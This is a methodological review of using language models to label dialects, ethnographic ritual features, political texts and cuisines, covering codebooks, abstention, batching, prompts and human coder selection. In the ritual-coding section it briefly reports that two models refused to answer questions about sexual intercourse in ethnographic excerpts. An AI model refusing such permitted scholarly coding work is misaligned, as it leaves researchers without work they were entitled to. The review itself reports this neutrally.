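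Editing with a language model may also remove some of the clues to a writer's dialect or native language. When Utami and Sasano had GPT-4o proofread or polish the abstracts from 2015 or earlier, the tuned Qwen model's accuracy on them fell from 73% to 48%, and the share of British abstracts it recognised fell from 56% to 11%. Recent texts may have been edited this way, so older results may overstate how accurately models can label them.

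### Rare varieties and where the text was found

Defaulting to a common variety can be reasonable, for example when a text has no clues and almost every text in the collection is American. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) shows how this puts rare languages at a disadvantage. Suppose 40% of all texts are English, one in a million is in some rare language, and a given sentence is a hundred times more probable in the rare language than in English. Multiplying the two factors still favours English by 4,000 to 1.

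How likely a sentence is to be in a particular language depends on where it came from. Louisiana Creole is very rare worldwide but common in online groups trying to revive it. If a tenth of the posts in such a group are in Creole and the rest are in English, the same sentence is about 11 times more likely to be Creole.

False positives can also outnumber correct labels when a language is rare. Dent and colleagues repeat an example in which 10,000 documents in a rare language are mixed in with 100 billion others. A classifier that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest returns 9,900 correct documents and 10 million wrong ones. Good results on a test set with equal numbers of each dialect therefore don't indicate how many labels will be right in a real collection.

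Telling the model where a text was posted, or limiting its options to the varieties that are plausible there, should help with both problems. But a model told that a tweet came from Cairo may answer "Egyptian" on that basis alone. If the label is meant to describe the language rather than the location, the validation sample should include writers who live outside their home region.

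## Coding cultural practices from ethnographic texts, and why studies disagree

Anthropologists who compare cultures work from ethnographies, long descriptions of how a people lives, and code each one for the practices it mentions. Many use the Human Relations Area Files (HRAF), a large archive of such texts. *A step-by-step method for cultural annotation by LLMs* argues for handing this work to language models, partly because existing databases are often inconsistent. Solís Arce (2025), in *Ethnographic Perspectives*, describes one such project, a dataset still being built by automating the coding of texts from HRAF, digitised books and journals.

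Two studies from 2026 disagree on whether models code texts well enough. In January, Goodall and colleagues concluded that models cannot yet replace expert coders of ethnography. In October, Nakamura, Tan and Yean argued in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that recent models agree with careful human coders about as well as those coders agree with each other. But they tested political texts rather than ethnography, and used different statistics from Goodall and colleagues.

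### Ritual features in 73 cultures

Goodall and colleagues tested seven models on 567 HRAF excerpts about rituals, which had a median length of 653 words. The excerpts were labelled for 121 features. Labels for 115 of these, such as a ritual's purpose or how much discomfort it caused, came from an existing database of rituals similar to the one analysed in *Ritual morphospace revisited*. The other six were new and recorded whether people sang, chanted, prayed, marched, danced or otherwise moved in unison.

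On the 115 features, mean F1 ranged from 0.12 for Llama 3.2, a very small model, to 0.41 for DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Averaged across features, DeepSeek found 64% of the cases the expert had marked, but only 36% of its own marks matched the expert's. The best models scored above 0.60 on features that ethnographers state outright, such as whether a ritual is a funeral or includes dancing, and below 0.30 on features a coder has to infer, such as psychological discomfort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Perplexity Sonar refused to answer questions about sexual intercourse.

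F1 can be low for rare features even when most labels are correct, and only about 16% of the expert's labels were "present". For example, if a practice occurs in 20 of 1,000 rituals, and a model finds all 20 but wrongly marks 49 others, it labels about 95% of the rituals correctly but has an F1 of 0.45. DeepSeek's F1 was 0.41, although its labels matched the expert's 84% of the time, about as often as if it had always answered "absent".

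Running a model several times helped identify doubtful labels, but only for some models. When GPT-OSS gave the same answer in most of ten runs, it was more likely to be right. Qwen 3, a small model, almost never changed its answer but was right only 67% of the time.

Scores also varied by region. F1 was about 0.04 lower for texts from Oceania, after adjusting for text length and other differences, and several models also did worse on texts from North America. Texts from Africa often scored higher than either, so the models did not simply get worse the further a culture was from the West. Perplexity Sonar did best on Europe, but it received only the ritual's name and details of the source, not the excerpts, and had to search the web. Its scores therefore partly measure how much information about each region is available online.

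A single expert labelled all but two of the 115 features. Nobody knows how closely a second expert would have matched the first, so an F1 of 0.41 can't be compared with human performance.

### People and models on the same scale

The six features about moving or making sound in unison do allow a comparison. Three experts worked in rotating pairs, coding each ritual separately and then resolving their differences by discussion. Before discussion, they agreed almost perfectly on singing (kappa 0.92) but poorly on "generic movement" (0.25), which covers any rhythmic movement in unison except marching and dancing.

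Goodall and colleagues argue that human agreement sets an approximate ceiling on what models can achieve. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.61 between human kappa and the models' average F1 across the six features. With only six points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

The two measures are also on different scales, because F1 does not correct for chance. Llama 3.2 marked nearly every practice as present in nearly every ritual and still got a mean F1 of 0.33 on the six features. DeepSeek, when asked about one feature at a time, got the same score by marking few practices and being right about 62% of them.

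The paper reports enough other figures to compare human coders and models on the same scale. Its measure of "positive agreement" is the F1 that one coder would get if the other's labels were the reference, and a model's kappa can be calculated from its precision and recall. For dancing in unison, GPT-OSS must have found 133 of the 182 rituals that included it and wrongly marked 14 others, which gives a kappa of 0.73. The table shows the model and prompt with the highest F1 for each practice.

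| Practice in unison | Kappa, two people | Kappa, best model | F1, two people | F1, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singing | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dancing | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Praying | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Chanting | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Marching | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Generic movement | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

On three of the six practices, the best model did slightly better than the human coders, so human agreement was not an upper limit. But the models did much worse than the coders on praying and on singing, which the coders found easy. Average kappa across all six practices was 0.57 for the human coders and 0.51 for the best models.

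That comparison overstates how well the models did, because it uses the best of 18 combinations of model and prompt for each practice, chosen after the results were known. The models' reference labels were also easier to match, because discussion had already removed some of the individual coders' errors. The best single combination had a mean F1 of 0.55, compared with 0.64 for the human coders.

Goodall and colleagues also report that human coders missed 51% of the practices that were present but rarely marked one that was absent (4% of the time), while most models marked too many. The 51% is hard to reconcile with how often the coders agreed. At that rate of agreement, the average coder can have missed at most about 25%, if at least one of the two coders had originally marked each practice in the final labels.

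The models' tendency to over-report also depended on the prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded the six practices one at a time, it found 74% of cases, and 44% of its positive labels were correct. When it coded all six at once, it found 45% of cases, and 56% of its positive labels were correct.

The larger models consistently marked more of the 115 features than the expert did. Some of those extra marks may be correct, since an expert working alone can miss things in a long text. In *Generating units of cultural analysis with large language models*, Syme, Motos and Placek (2026) had GPT-4 code descriptions of ritual fasting in 56 societies from HRAF, and its labels drew attention to practices that the human coders had systematically missed.

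On average, the models agreed with each other less than people did. The mean kappa was 0.57 between people and 0.42 between five of the models, and the two models from OpenAI reached 0.60 with each other. Including the other two models lowers the mean to 0.23, but Llama 3.2 marked almost everything and Perplexity Sonar did not have the text.

### Fourteen political-science tasks

Nakamura, Tan and Yean took 13 studies from leading political-science journals and added one as a hard case, on whether speeches at the United Nations present climate change as a security threat. For each study they chose one yes-or-no question and 100 random texts, such as manifesto sentences, survey answers or newspaper paragraphs. All three, who were PhD students, labelled every text without discussing it, and 13 models labelled the same texts using the same codebooks. Agreement among the three people varied widely.

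| Concept | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 99% | 0.87 |
| Taxes | 93% | 0.75 |
| Fiscal policy | 88% | 0.73 |
| Finance | 86% | 0.64 |
| Moral rhetoric | 85% | 0.46 |
| Climate security | 87% | 0.43 |
| Gun control | 72% | 0.41 |
| Western dysfunction | 89% | 0.39 |
| Fund allocation | 85% | 0.38 |
| Commercial issues | 90% | 0.37 |
| Art of rulership | 75% | 0.36 |
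| Adversary's domestic politics | 64% | 0.27 |
| Smoking-ban enforcement | 70% | 0.22 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53% | −0.02 |

In the top seven tasks, the human coders' alpha averaged 0.61. Twelve of the 13 models (all except Mistral 7B, the oldest) had an average alpha with the human coders of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the bottom seven tasks, the human coders averaged 0.28, and the same 12 models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44.

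Any consistent coder, including a model, can agree with people more than they agree with each other. Suppose each text has a usual reading, and two people each depart from it on a random 20% of texts. With yes-or-no labels, they will agree with each other on 68% of texts, while a model that always gives the usual reading will agree with each of them on 80%. The usual reading could still be wrong. For emotive rhetoric, the three people agreed no more often than chance, so a model's agreement with them would have been weak evidence that its labels were correct.

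People and models also tended to disagree about the same texts. The three people were unanimous on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts. A random pair of models disagreed on about 8% of those texts and about a quarter of the rest. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules, and found that rewriting one vague codebook raised agreement.

People and models might also struggle with the same texts because both lack specialist knowledge. To check this, the researchers had five experts on climate security or fiscal policy each label 20 texts. The experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models were most divided. The hard texts were evidently still hard for experts, though the test covered only 40 texts.

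The study also included 165 crowd workers in the United States, who labelled 20 texts each, half of them chosen because models disagreed about them. The crowd workers' average alpha with the three researchers was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models on the same texts. Models agreed with the researchers more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 tasks.

GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, had drafted the codebooks from the published articles. The researchers checked and revised its drafts, but the wording may still have suited models better than people. They therefore repeated the test on three other studies with detailed codebooks that experts had written or adapted. One task was to sort violent incidents in Pakistan into 12 types. Claude Opus 4.6 had an alpha of 0.67 with the original labels and GPT-5.5 had 0.64, while the three researchers averaged 0.46. The models may have seen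 some of these labels in training, since the dataset dates from 2015. On the other two studies, the best models agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders agreed with each other, but weaker models often did not.

### What could explain the opposite verdicts

The studies disagree partly because they apply different standards. Goodall and colleagues ask whether a model is reliable enough to code ethnographies unsupervised, whereas Nakamura and colleagues ask whether it does as well as particular people. A model can meet the second standard without meeting the first. On generic movement, for example, the best model did as well as the experts, but neither produced labels reliable enough to use.

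The choice of metric explains more of the disagreement between studies. On the six features with two human coders, the gap between people and the best models is modest when both are measured with kappa, and it overlaps with the range in the political tasks. This gap can't be calculated for the other 115 features, where models scored low, because there is no human figure for comparison.

Newer models are probably not the main reason for the better political results. GPT-OSS 20B came close to human agreement on the political texts, while GPT-OSS 120B, a larger model from the same family, reached only 0.41 on the ritual features. Two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also did well on the political texts. Today's leading models may well do better on rituals than any Goodall and colleagues tested, but neither study can show by how much.

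Goodall and colleagues put text length first among their explanations. In longer excerpts, models marked more absent practices as present, but they also found slightly more of the practices that were present. The net effect was small, with F1 falling by less than 0.02 for each standard deviation increase in log length. In the political tasks, people disagreed more about longer texts, but length had no clear effect on disagreement among models. Length therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, although neither study compared long and short versions of the same material.

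Neither study can isolate the effect of rare features. Rarity lowers alpha for both people and models, so in the political tasks it affects both scores being compared. On the 115 ritual features it lowers the models' F1, but there is no human score to show how much of the shortfall rarity causes. Fifteen of those features had more than two options, and the models' odds of correctly detecting one of these were 90% lower than for a yes-or-no feature.

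The two groups of human coders had more similar levels of agreement than their descriptions suggest. Before discussion, the ritual experts had a mean kappa of 0.57, and the untrained political coders had a mean alpha of 0.45 over all 14 tasks. The small test with five experts suggests that subject knowledge alone would not have raised the political coders' alpha much. Practice with the codebook, which they did not have, might have raised it more.

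The remaining possible explanations are the ethnographic material and the definitions of what to look for, but their effects cannot be separated using these two studies. Syme and colleagues provide the most useful evidence because their texts came from the same archive. They report that GPT-4, an older model than most of those in the ritual study, matched or exceeded human coders on well-defined variables. Their variables were all yes-or-no, and they refined the definitions after reviewing cases where coders disagreed. In the ritual study, the models worked from brief definitions without examples, which Goodall and colleagues list as a limitation.

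Models can also do well on unfamiliar cultural material when the features are concrete. In *A molecular clock for writing systems reveals the quantitative impact* (2026), Claude coded the world's scripts for 50 structural features. Two people who did not know the scripts' dates coded a sample of 40. Kappa was 0.88 between the two people and 0.93 between them and Claude. The only feature with a low kappa was curved strokes, though raw agreement on it was 93%.

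These results suggest that clear definitions matter at least as much as the subject, but the fasting and script studies also covered things that are easier to code. A fairer test would have several experts and several models code the same ethnographic excerpts, first with brief definitions and then with detailed ones. For now, a researcher can reasonably try a model on yes-or-no questions about practices that ethnographers state outright, and leave moods, intensities and anything else that must be inferred to human coders.

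## Writing the codebook and instructing the model

Before anyone labels an item, the researcher has to decide what the label should record. General Tso's chicken gets one label by origin and another by present use, so a study that needs both needs two columns. Most of the codebook then consists of rules for applying that decision to awkward cases.

### Defining the categories

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* includes a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, and its layout would also suit cultural labels. The entry for "assassination" first defines it as an attempt by someone outside the state to kill a specific person. It then adds that the category includes bodies found with bullet wounds and excludes drone strikes, which have their own category. The positive example is an imam murdered by unknown attackers. The negative example is a woman and her son injured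 by unknown attackers, which counts as terrorism because the attackers do not seem to have targeted them in particular. Because the two examples are similar, they help clarify the boundary between assassination and terrorism.

In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), codebook entries also listed the categories that coders were likely to confuse. The model had to name the strongest alternative to its label and the rule that excluded that alternative. In a codebook of Chinese cuisines, the Sichuan entry would list Hunan, and a model choosing Sichuan would have to explain why the dish wasn't Hunanese. These explanations can help a researcher find unclear rules, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its label.

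For each document in the Pakistani data, the same researchers used software to select up to nine of the codebook's 12 entries for the prompt, based on similarity to the text and on which categories are easily confused. The selection included the right category for 97% of documents. This method would save more space with a longer codebook, such as one covering a hundred city dialects, but the model is very unlikely to label an item correctly if the right entry is missing.

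Models can also apply a rule more literally than its author intended. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), Claude Opus 4.7 labelled conversations between users and assistants. It omitted a label about internet access when a user posted a link without telling the assistant to open it. The researchers had meant the label to cover such cases, so they rewrote the instruction, tested it on conversations they had already labelled, and reran the affected items. The model added the label to 105 of them and removed it from 14.

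A trained person might have filled that gap from experience. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) cites evidence that models code better when explicit rules replace such unwritten conventions. But McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) point out in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* that the comparison with human coders is no longer fair if only the model receives the extra rules. The simplest solution is to add each clarification to one codebook used for both the model and the human coders. This seems to be unusual, because researchers rarely copy codebook instructions word for word into their prompts, according to *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026).

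### A fusion dish, before and after revision

Suppose a recipe collection includes a bulgogi taco, which is Korean-style marinated beef in a Mexican tortilla, popular at food trucks in Los Angeles. The first draft of the codebook has a one-line entry, "Korean: food from Korea", and coders must pick one cuisine. Without breaking any rule, one coder picks Korean because of the beef, another picks Mexican because it is a taco, and a third picks American because it is popular in Los Angeles.

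The revised codebook asks which cooking traditions the main parts of a dish come from, and it allows several answers. The entry for Korean now looks like this:

| Part of the entry | Rule |
|---|---|
| Definition | At least one main part of the dish is a Korean preparation |
| Include | Korean dishes cooked anywhere, including by Korean communities abroad |
| Exclude | Dishes with only a Korean sauce or garnish |
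| Mixed dishes | Add a label for every other tradition that supplies a main part |
| Easily confused with | Japanese, especially for grilled beef |
| Positive example | Bulgogi taco: Korean and Mexican |
| Negative example | Beef taco topped with kimchi: Mexican only |

All three coders should now label the taco Korean and Mexican. Other rules would be just as defensible. This rule ignores the dish's American history, so someone studying immigrant cooking would want a second column for where the dish was created. A pilot would probably also show that coders disagree about what counts as a "main part", so the codebook would need examples of one.

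Some mixtures of cuisines have become traditions of their own. Lomo saltado, a stir-fry of beef and soy sauce, belongs to chifa, the cooking of Peru's Chinese community. The codebook has to specify whether such a dish gets one label, "chifa", or two, "Chinese" and "Peruvian". With two labels, a researcher can still find chifa dishes by searching for the pair, but the results will also include a modern chef's experiments.

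The codebook also needs separate options for "none applies" and "cannot tell". A protein shake belongs to no cuisine on the list, whereas a recipe called "Grandma's stew" with no ingredients might belong to any of them. Only the shake can be counted as not Korean. If coders label 300 of 1,000 recipes Korean and can't tell for another 50, the Korean share is between 30% and 35%, assuming the other labels are right. Nakamura and colleagues propose ranges like this for texts that can't be classified using the codebook. They warn that labeling every unclear text "no" may raise agreement but make the labels less valid.

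Coders and models could overuse "cannot tell" to avoid hard decisions. To prevent this, a prompt in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) allows "uncertain" only when the passage does not contain enough information to decide. A cuisine codebook could similarly require a label for a recipe without a title if the ingredients and method are enough to identify the cuisine.

### What clearer rules did for agreement

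Nakamura and colleagues tested a revised codebook on one of the tasks where people had agreed least. Coders had to decide whether documents from Cold War crises were mainly about an adversary's politics and will to fight or about military matters. The three researchers and 13 models used the new codebook to relabel the same 100 texts. Alpha among the researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed with the researchers more than before, and several reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small, older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complex.

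The researchers say the revision gave clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But these parts are almost identical in the two versions printed in the paper's appendix. The main difference is four worked examples, two political and two military. If the coders used the versions as printed, most of the revision's effect came from these examples.

Practice may explain part of the human gain, since the researchers had labelled these texts before. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the revised codebook also improved the work of crowd workers, each of whom saw only one version. The models' gains are harder to interpret, because less erratic human labels would raise agreement even if the models' labels didn't change. The experiment covered only one concept. Still, adding examples takes little effort, and these results are a good reason to try it before blaming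 the coders.

To find rules that need work, Nakamura and colleagues recommend labelling a small random sample by hand, then running several models on more texts and reviewing the texts that the models label differently. Experts tended to disagree about such texts too, as the previous section described. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) applies a similar method with six models and revises the codebook using their conflicting labels and explanations. Revision can stop when clearer wording no longer settles the disagreements. But reviewing disagreements misses any mistake that all the models make, so the random sample is still necessary.

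### The option to abstain

*NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) gives a clear example of such a shared mistake. The researchers collected YouTube comments about young people leaving Nepal, written in Nepali, English or a mixture. Three native speakers labelled 300 of them for the writer's stance on migration, main motive, values and emotion, which together make up what the paper calls a persona. Coders could also mark a comment as having no persona, and the speakers' final labels put 116 comments (39%) in this category. Many of these mentioned money or politics without taking a view on migration.

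GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the same comments in three ways. The researchers first pasted 20 to 50 comments at a time into each model's chat window and required a full set of labels for every comment. They then sent the comments one at a time through an API, which lets software query the model directly, and still required full labels. Finally, they repeated the API step but let the models answer "no persona".

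The table shows agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure for three or more coders. The researchers scored each speaker or model against the labels on which two of the speakers agreed, leaving out the speaker being scored (see the next section). The F1 scores are averages over categories and the four kinds of label.

| Coders | Kappa with each other | F1, all comments | F1, comments with a persona |
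|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Models, chat batches | 0.17 | 0.34–0.40 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Models, one comment at a time | 0.72 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Models, one at a time, may abstain | 0.65 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.78–0.86 |

When the models had to choose a persona, they agreed with each other more than the native speakers did, yet they gave personas to all 116 comments that had none. Someone who checked only whether the models agreed would have accepted these labels. Letting the models abstain fixed most of the problem. For example, one commenter asked for a video about corruption at a development trust. In the chat batches, which also required a choice, all three models labelled this comment as anger at the political system. When they could abstain, all three correctly answered "no persona".

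Allowing the models to abstain improved their scores only on comments with no persona, where any forced choice is wrong. On comments that had one, their scores were about the same or slightly lower. The benefit will therefore depend on how many items fit none of the labels. A collection of restaurant menus may have very few, while one of comments or ethnographic excerpts could have many.

The models still made mistakes about when to abstain. Their F1 for finding comments without a persona ranged from 0.79 to 0.87. Of the 184 comments that did have a persona, Gemini abstained on 4.9%, Claude on 8.2% and GPT-5.2 on 15.8%. These figures imply that GPT-5.2 wrongly abstained on 29 comments and wrongly gave a persona to about 13, while Claude wrongly abstained on 15 and wrongly gave a persona to about 30. A researcher who wants to avoid assigning personas to comments that have none might prefer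 GPT-5.2, even though Gemini did best overall.

The comparison with people also has limits. It leaves out the comments on which the two reference speakers disagreed, which are probably the hardest. The models' instructions included two examples of "no persona" that the human guidelines lacked. All three speakers were part of the research team, so it isn't clear how well outside coders would have done.

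### One item at a time or many

As well as changing the batching, Nyachhyon and colleagues switched from a chat window to an API, changed the output format and used different default settings. Any of these could have contributed to the rise in kappa from 0.17 to 0.72, so the rise does not show that batching causes bad labels.

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, changed only the batch size, giving eight models up to 1,000 tweets per prompt. The tweets were about content moderation and came from Gilardi and colleagues' study. For six of the models, accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt was within two percentage points of accuracy with one tweet. Asking for up to ten labels at once also reduced accuracy only slightly for every model but one. Sending 25 tweets per prompt and asking for four labels at a time would reduce 400,000 requests to 4,000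 and save more than 80% of the cost.

This suggests that something other than batch size caused much of the trouble with the Nepali comments. But the tweets were short and in English, and Pipal and colleagues do not claim that their result extends to longer texts or other languages. A careful project would start with one item per prompt and use larger batches only if the labels on a test sample stay the same. Requiring the model to return each item's identification number with its label guards against matching labels to the wrong items.

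Zupic (2026), in *A Human-Centered Workflow for Using Large Language Models in Content Analysis*, recommends drafting prompts in a chat window, with a new conversation for each document, and then piloting them on 10 to 20 documents through an API. The API pilot is important because the Nepali results show how much labels can differ between two set-ups. Zupic also suggests having the model copy out the words that support its label, which makes it easier to check whether the evidence is in the text.

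### Prompt wording and language

McLaren and colleagues tested six open models on four political labelling tasks, keeping the codebook fixed while changing other parts of the prompt. On sentences about the effects of climate change, telling Llama 3.1 that it was an expert political scientist cut its F1 from 0.57 to 0.23, while telling it to reason step by step raised its F1 to 0.64. On economic news, the same step-by-step prompt cut DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.71 to 0.47. Averaged over the models, neither the expert role nor the step-by-step prompt made much difference.

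Adding labelled examples also had mixed effects. It raised DeepSeek R1's score on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68 but slightly lowered the average scores of GPT-OSS and Qwen 3, the two best models without examples. The researchers appear to have run each set-up once, with settings that allow some randomness, so the small differences may be noise. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and such changes may affect newer ones less.

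The choice of model mattered more, with average F1 differing by over 0.15 between the best and worst. McLaren and colleagues therefore recommend shortlisting models by cost and comparing them on human-labelled items with a plain prompt. They would then add examples, and try personas or step-by-step instructions only if the results are still poor.

McLaren and colleagues call prompt engineering the decision with the least impact, whereas *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls prompt design "often the most consequential decision". Much of this disagreement may come from different definitions of the prompt. McLaren and colleagues ranked additions to a fixed codebook, and Nakamura and colleagues likewise found that assigning a role mattered less than explicit rules. Defining a label such as "Korean" is probably a better use of a researcher's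 time than telling the model it is a food historian.

Small changes in wording can still affect results. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) report that choices such as prompt phrasing and model can shift outcomes in strategy research by 12 to 85 percentage points. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes measuring how stable labels are across prompts that mean the same thing. A simple version is to write five such prompts, run them all on the same items and count how many labels change. Nakamura and colleagues found that for most models, labels changed more on texts that people disagreed about, so items whose labels change are good candidates for human review.

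There is little evidence on which language to write the instructions in. Nyachhyon and colleagues cite studies in which the prompt's language affected how well models imitated survey answers from different countries and what moral judgements they gave. Labelling is a different task, so these results show only that the choice might matter. For texts in Nepali or Arabic, it is worth having a fluent speaker translate the instructions and comparing the translation with the original on the same human-labelled items. The category names should stay identical in both, so any difference comes from the instructions.

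### Repeated runs and votes between models

Running a prompt several times and keeping the most common label removes some random variation. *ReviewMap* (2026), a study of comments by peer reviewers, combines this with a vote between models. Three models each labelled every comment three times. Each model's most common label became its answer, and the three answers then went to a second vote. For the finer yes-or-no labels, the result was "unresolved" unless at least two votes agreed at each stage. Failed outputs did not count as votes.

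For the main label, ties went to the first run or to the first model in a fixed order. Sending ties to a person would be safer for cultural labels. If one model labels a dish Korean, another Japanese and a third Chinese, a fixed order picks one model's answer and hides the disagreement.

Repetition cannot correct a mistake that a model makes every time, as Qwen 3 often did in the ritual study. A model's consistency across repeated runs is also not directly comparable to a person's consistency when coding the same text twice. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), a study of ancient myths, models repeated the task almost immediately, while the human expert waited between five weeks and ten months, so the expert's consistency also reflects changes in judgement over time.

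Majority voting among models works best when the models make unrelated mistakes. If three models are each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 90% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time if they all make the same mistakes. On the Nepali comments, the majority vote with abstention had an F1 of 0.74 against the speakers' final labels, while Gemini alone scored 0.75.

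Models are likely to share mistakes because they learn from similar text and, in a labelling project, follow the same instructions. If the instructions force a choice, every model will make one. If most of the text they learned from treats a dish as Italian, they may all label it Italian, even when the cook and the recipe are Albanian.

Zupic suggests that agreement between models can substitute for reliability and validity when no human labels exist. Agreement is reasonable evidence that labels don't depend on one particular model, but the Nepali study shows why it can't establish validity. Models that give the same label may all be wrong, and only human labels or an outside record can show whether they are. Disagreement is more informative, because if an item has one right label and three models each give a different one, at least two of them are wrong.

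### Freezing the prompt before the final test

A revision that improves the score on a set of items may fit the quirks of those items instead of the task. Suppose a researcher tests 20 prompts on a sample of 100 items, and each prompt would be right on 80% of the whole collection. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 87% on the sample by luck. Real prompts tend to fail on the same items, which usually makes this inflation smaller but doesn't remove it.

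McLaren and colleagues recommend dividing the human-labelled items into three parts. The researcher takes examples for the prompt from the first part and uses the second to compare models and prompts. The third stays unused until the codebook, model, prompt, batch size and voting rule are final. The researcher then tests the model on it once, reports the score and records the exact prompt and model version. A project that gives the model the human coders' codebook unchanged and doesn't tune the prompt needs no third part.

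If the final test exposes a bad rule, the researcher can still fix it, but the test items then become development data. The revised codebook needs a new test on items that were not used in the revision.

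## Choosing the human coders and the validation sample

The choice of qualified coders depends on what the codebook says a label records. A lifelong resident of Seoul can judge what people eat there now, but may know little about the Korean food trucks of Los Angeles. A food historian may know where a dish was invented but be unable to recognise it by sight.

### What different coders can see

| Coder | Likely to know | May miss |
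|---|---|---|
| Resident | Current habits and slang | Traditions in other parts of the country |
| Member of the diaspora | Food and speech of communities abroad | Recent changes in the home country |
| Trained specialist | History, and how neighbouring traditions differ | Everyday practices that few people have written about |
| Crowd worker | Famous dishes and customs | Regional detail, and the finer rules of a long codebook |

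Nationality alone is a weak qualification for a coder. In *FoodieQA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had eight native Chinese speakers from various provinces answer multiple-choice questions about regional Chinese dishes without looking anything up. They answered 56% of the 705 text questions correctly, with a kappa of 0.47. On the 307 questions within their own knowledge, accuracy was 86% and kappa was 0.81. This implies they got only about a third of the other questions right. Part of the gap arises because coders had to guess when they didn't know an answer. A labelling project should let coders mark an item as outside their knowledge and pass it to someone else.

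People with no particular link to a culture can still tell roughly where images of it come from. In *Crossroads of Continents* (2024), 14 people tried to identify the origins of cultural images. Their accuracy on countries ranged from 4% to 47%, with a median of 19%, but all of them got the continent right at least 69% of the time.

Long residence doesn't always make up for having grown up elsewhere. In *DIALECTALARABICMMLU*, Altakrori, Habash and colleagues (2025) had teams of translators put exam questions into five Arabic dialects. The Emirati translators were three Palestinians living in the United Arab Emirates, and they sometimes used Saudi words instead of more common local ones. Emirati was the only dialect to average below 4 on a five-point quality scale. The Saudi translators were three Syrians, but their translations scored above 4. A trial on real items is therefore a better guide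 than birthplace. Recognising a dialect is easier than writing it, so long-term residents may do better at labelling than at translation.

Some projects set strict rules about coders' backgrounds. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) required ten years' residence and two native parents, while *JuICE* (2026) required coders to have spent half their lives in the country. The six coders in *VideoNorms* (2025) had all lived their whole lives in the country of their birth and called themselves monocultural. Such rules suit labels about present life in a country, but they would be a mistake for a codebook that counts Korean food cooked abroad as Korean, because they exclude the people who know that food best. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) records coders' culture and country of residence separately, so a researcher can check whether people at home and abroad label differently.

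Coders can also fail to meet a study's stated criteria. *CulturALL* (2026) states that its coders were native speakers or had lived and studied in the language community for more than five consecutive years, but its table of coders lists the coder for Japanese as a Chinese national with ten years of study and one year of residence.

A coder's demographic group doesn't always show whether they have the relevant experience. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites research on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, where coders needed to know the local language and gang activity. A formal specialism may not be enough either. On the regional cuisine questions in *CulturalMenuBench*, which covered the whole country, a generalist food critic scored 63%, the Sichuan and Hunan specialist 65%, and the Cantonese and Fujian specialist 55%. These scores don't show how well the specialists know their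 own regions.

If qualified coders are scarce, they should label the items that most require their expertise. *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets* (2024) examined 12 datasets built for tasks other than dialect identification and found that in eight of them, coders agreed less on strongly dialectal sentences. The paper recommends sending such sentences to native speakers of the dialect, while any Arabic speaker can label text close to Modern Standard Arabic.

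Native speakers also need to judge items from other countries. If a Tunisian coder sees only tweets from Tunisia, they can answer "valid" every time and appear accurate. *NADI 2024* (2024), a competition in Arabic dialect identification, had three coders from each country judge every sample, wherever it came from. The organisers think this made the task harder than in earlier studies, but it also tests whether coders can reject sentences that aren't valid in their own dialect.

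### Why coders should work separately

With one coder, a researcher can't tell whether a disagreement is the model's mistake or the coder's. A second coder shows how often two people differ, and a third can break most ties. Some tests of whether a model can replace a person also require at least three labels per item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) allows the three labels to come from different people for different items, so a large team can share the work.

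Coders should not discuss items before recording their labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the three researchers avoided such discussions because talking could produce shared rules that were not in the codebook, and so were unavailable to the models. Discussion is useful in a pilot if the researcher adds any new rules to the codebook.

It is even more important to hide the model's answers from the coders. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccination, with five people per excerpt. When they couldn't see the labels GPT-4 had suggested, a majority of the five chose only 40% of them. When other groups saw the suggestions, this rose to 81–87%, even when the screen said that they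 came from AI.

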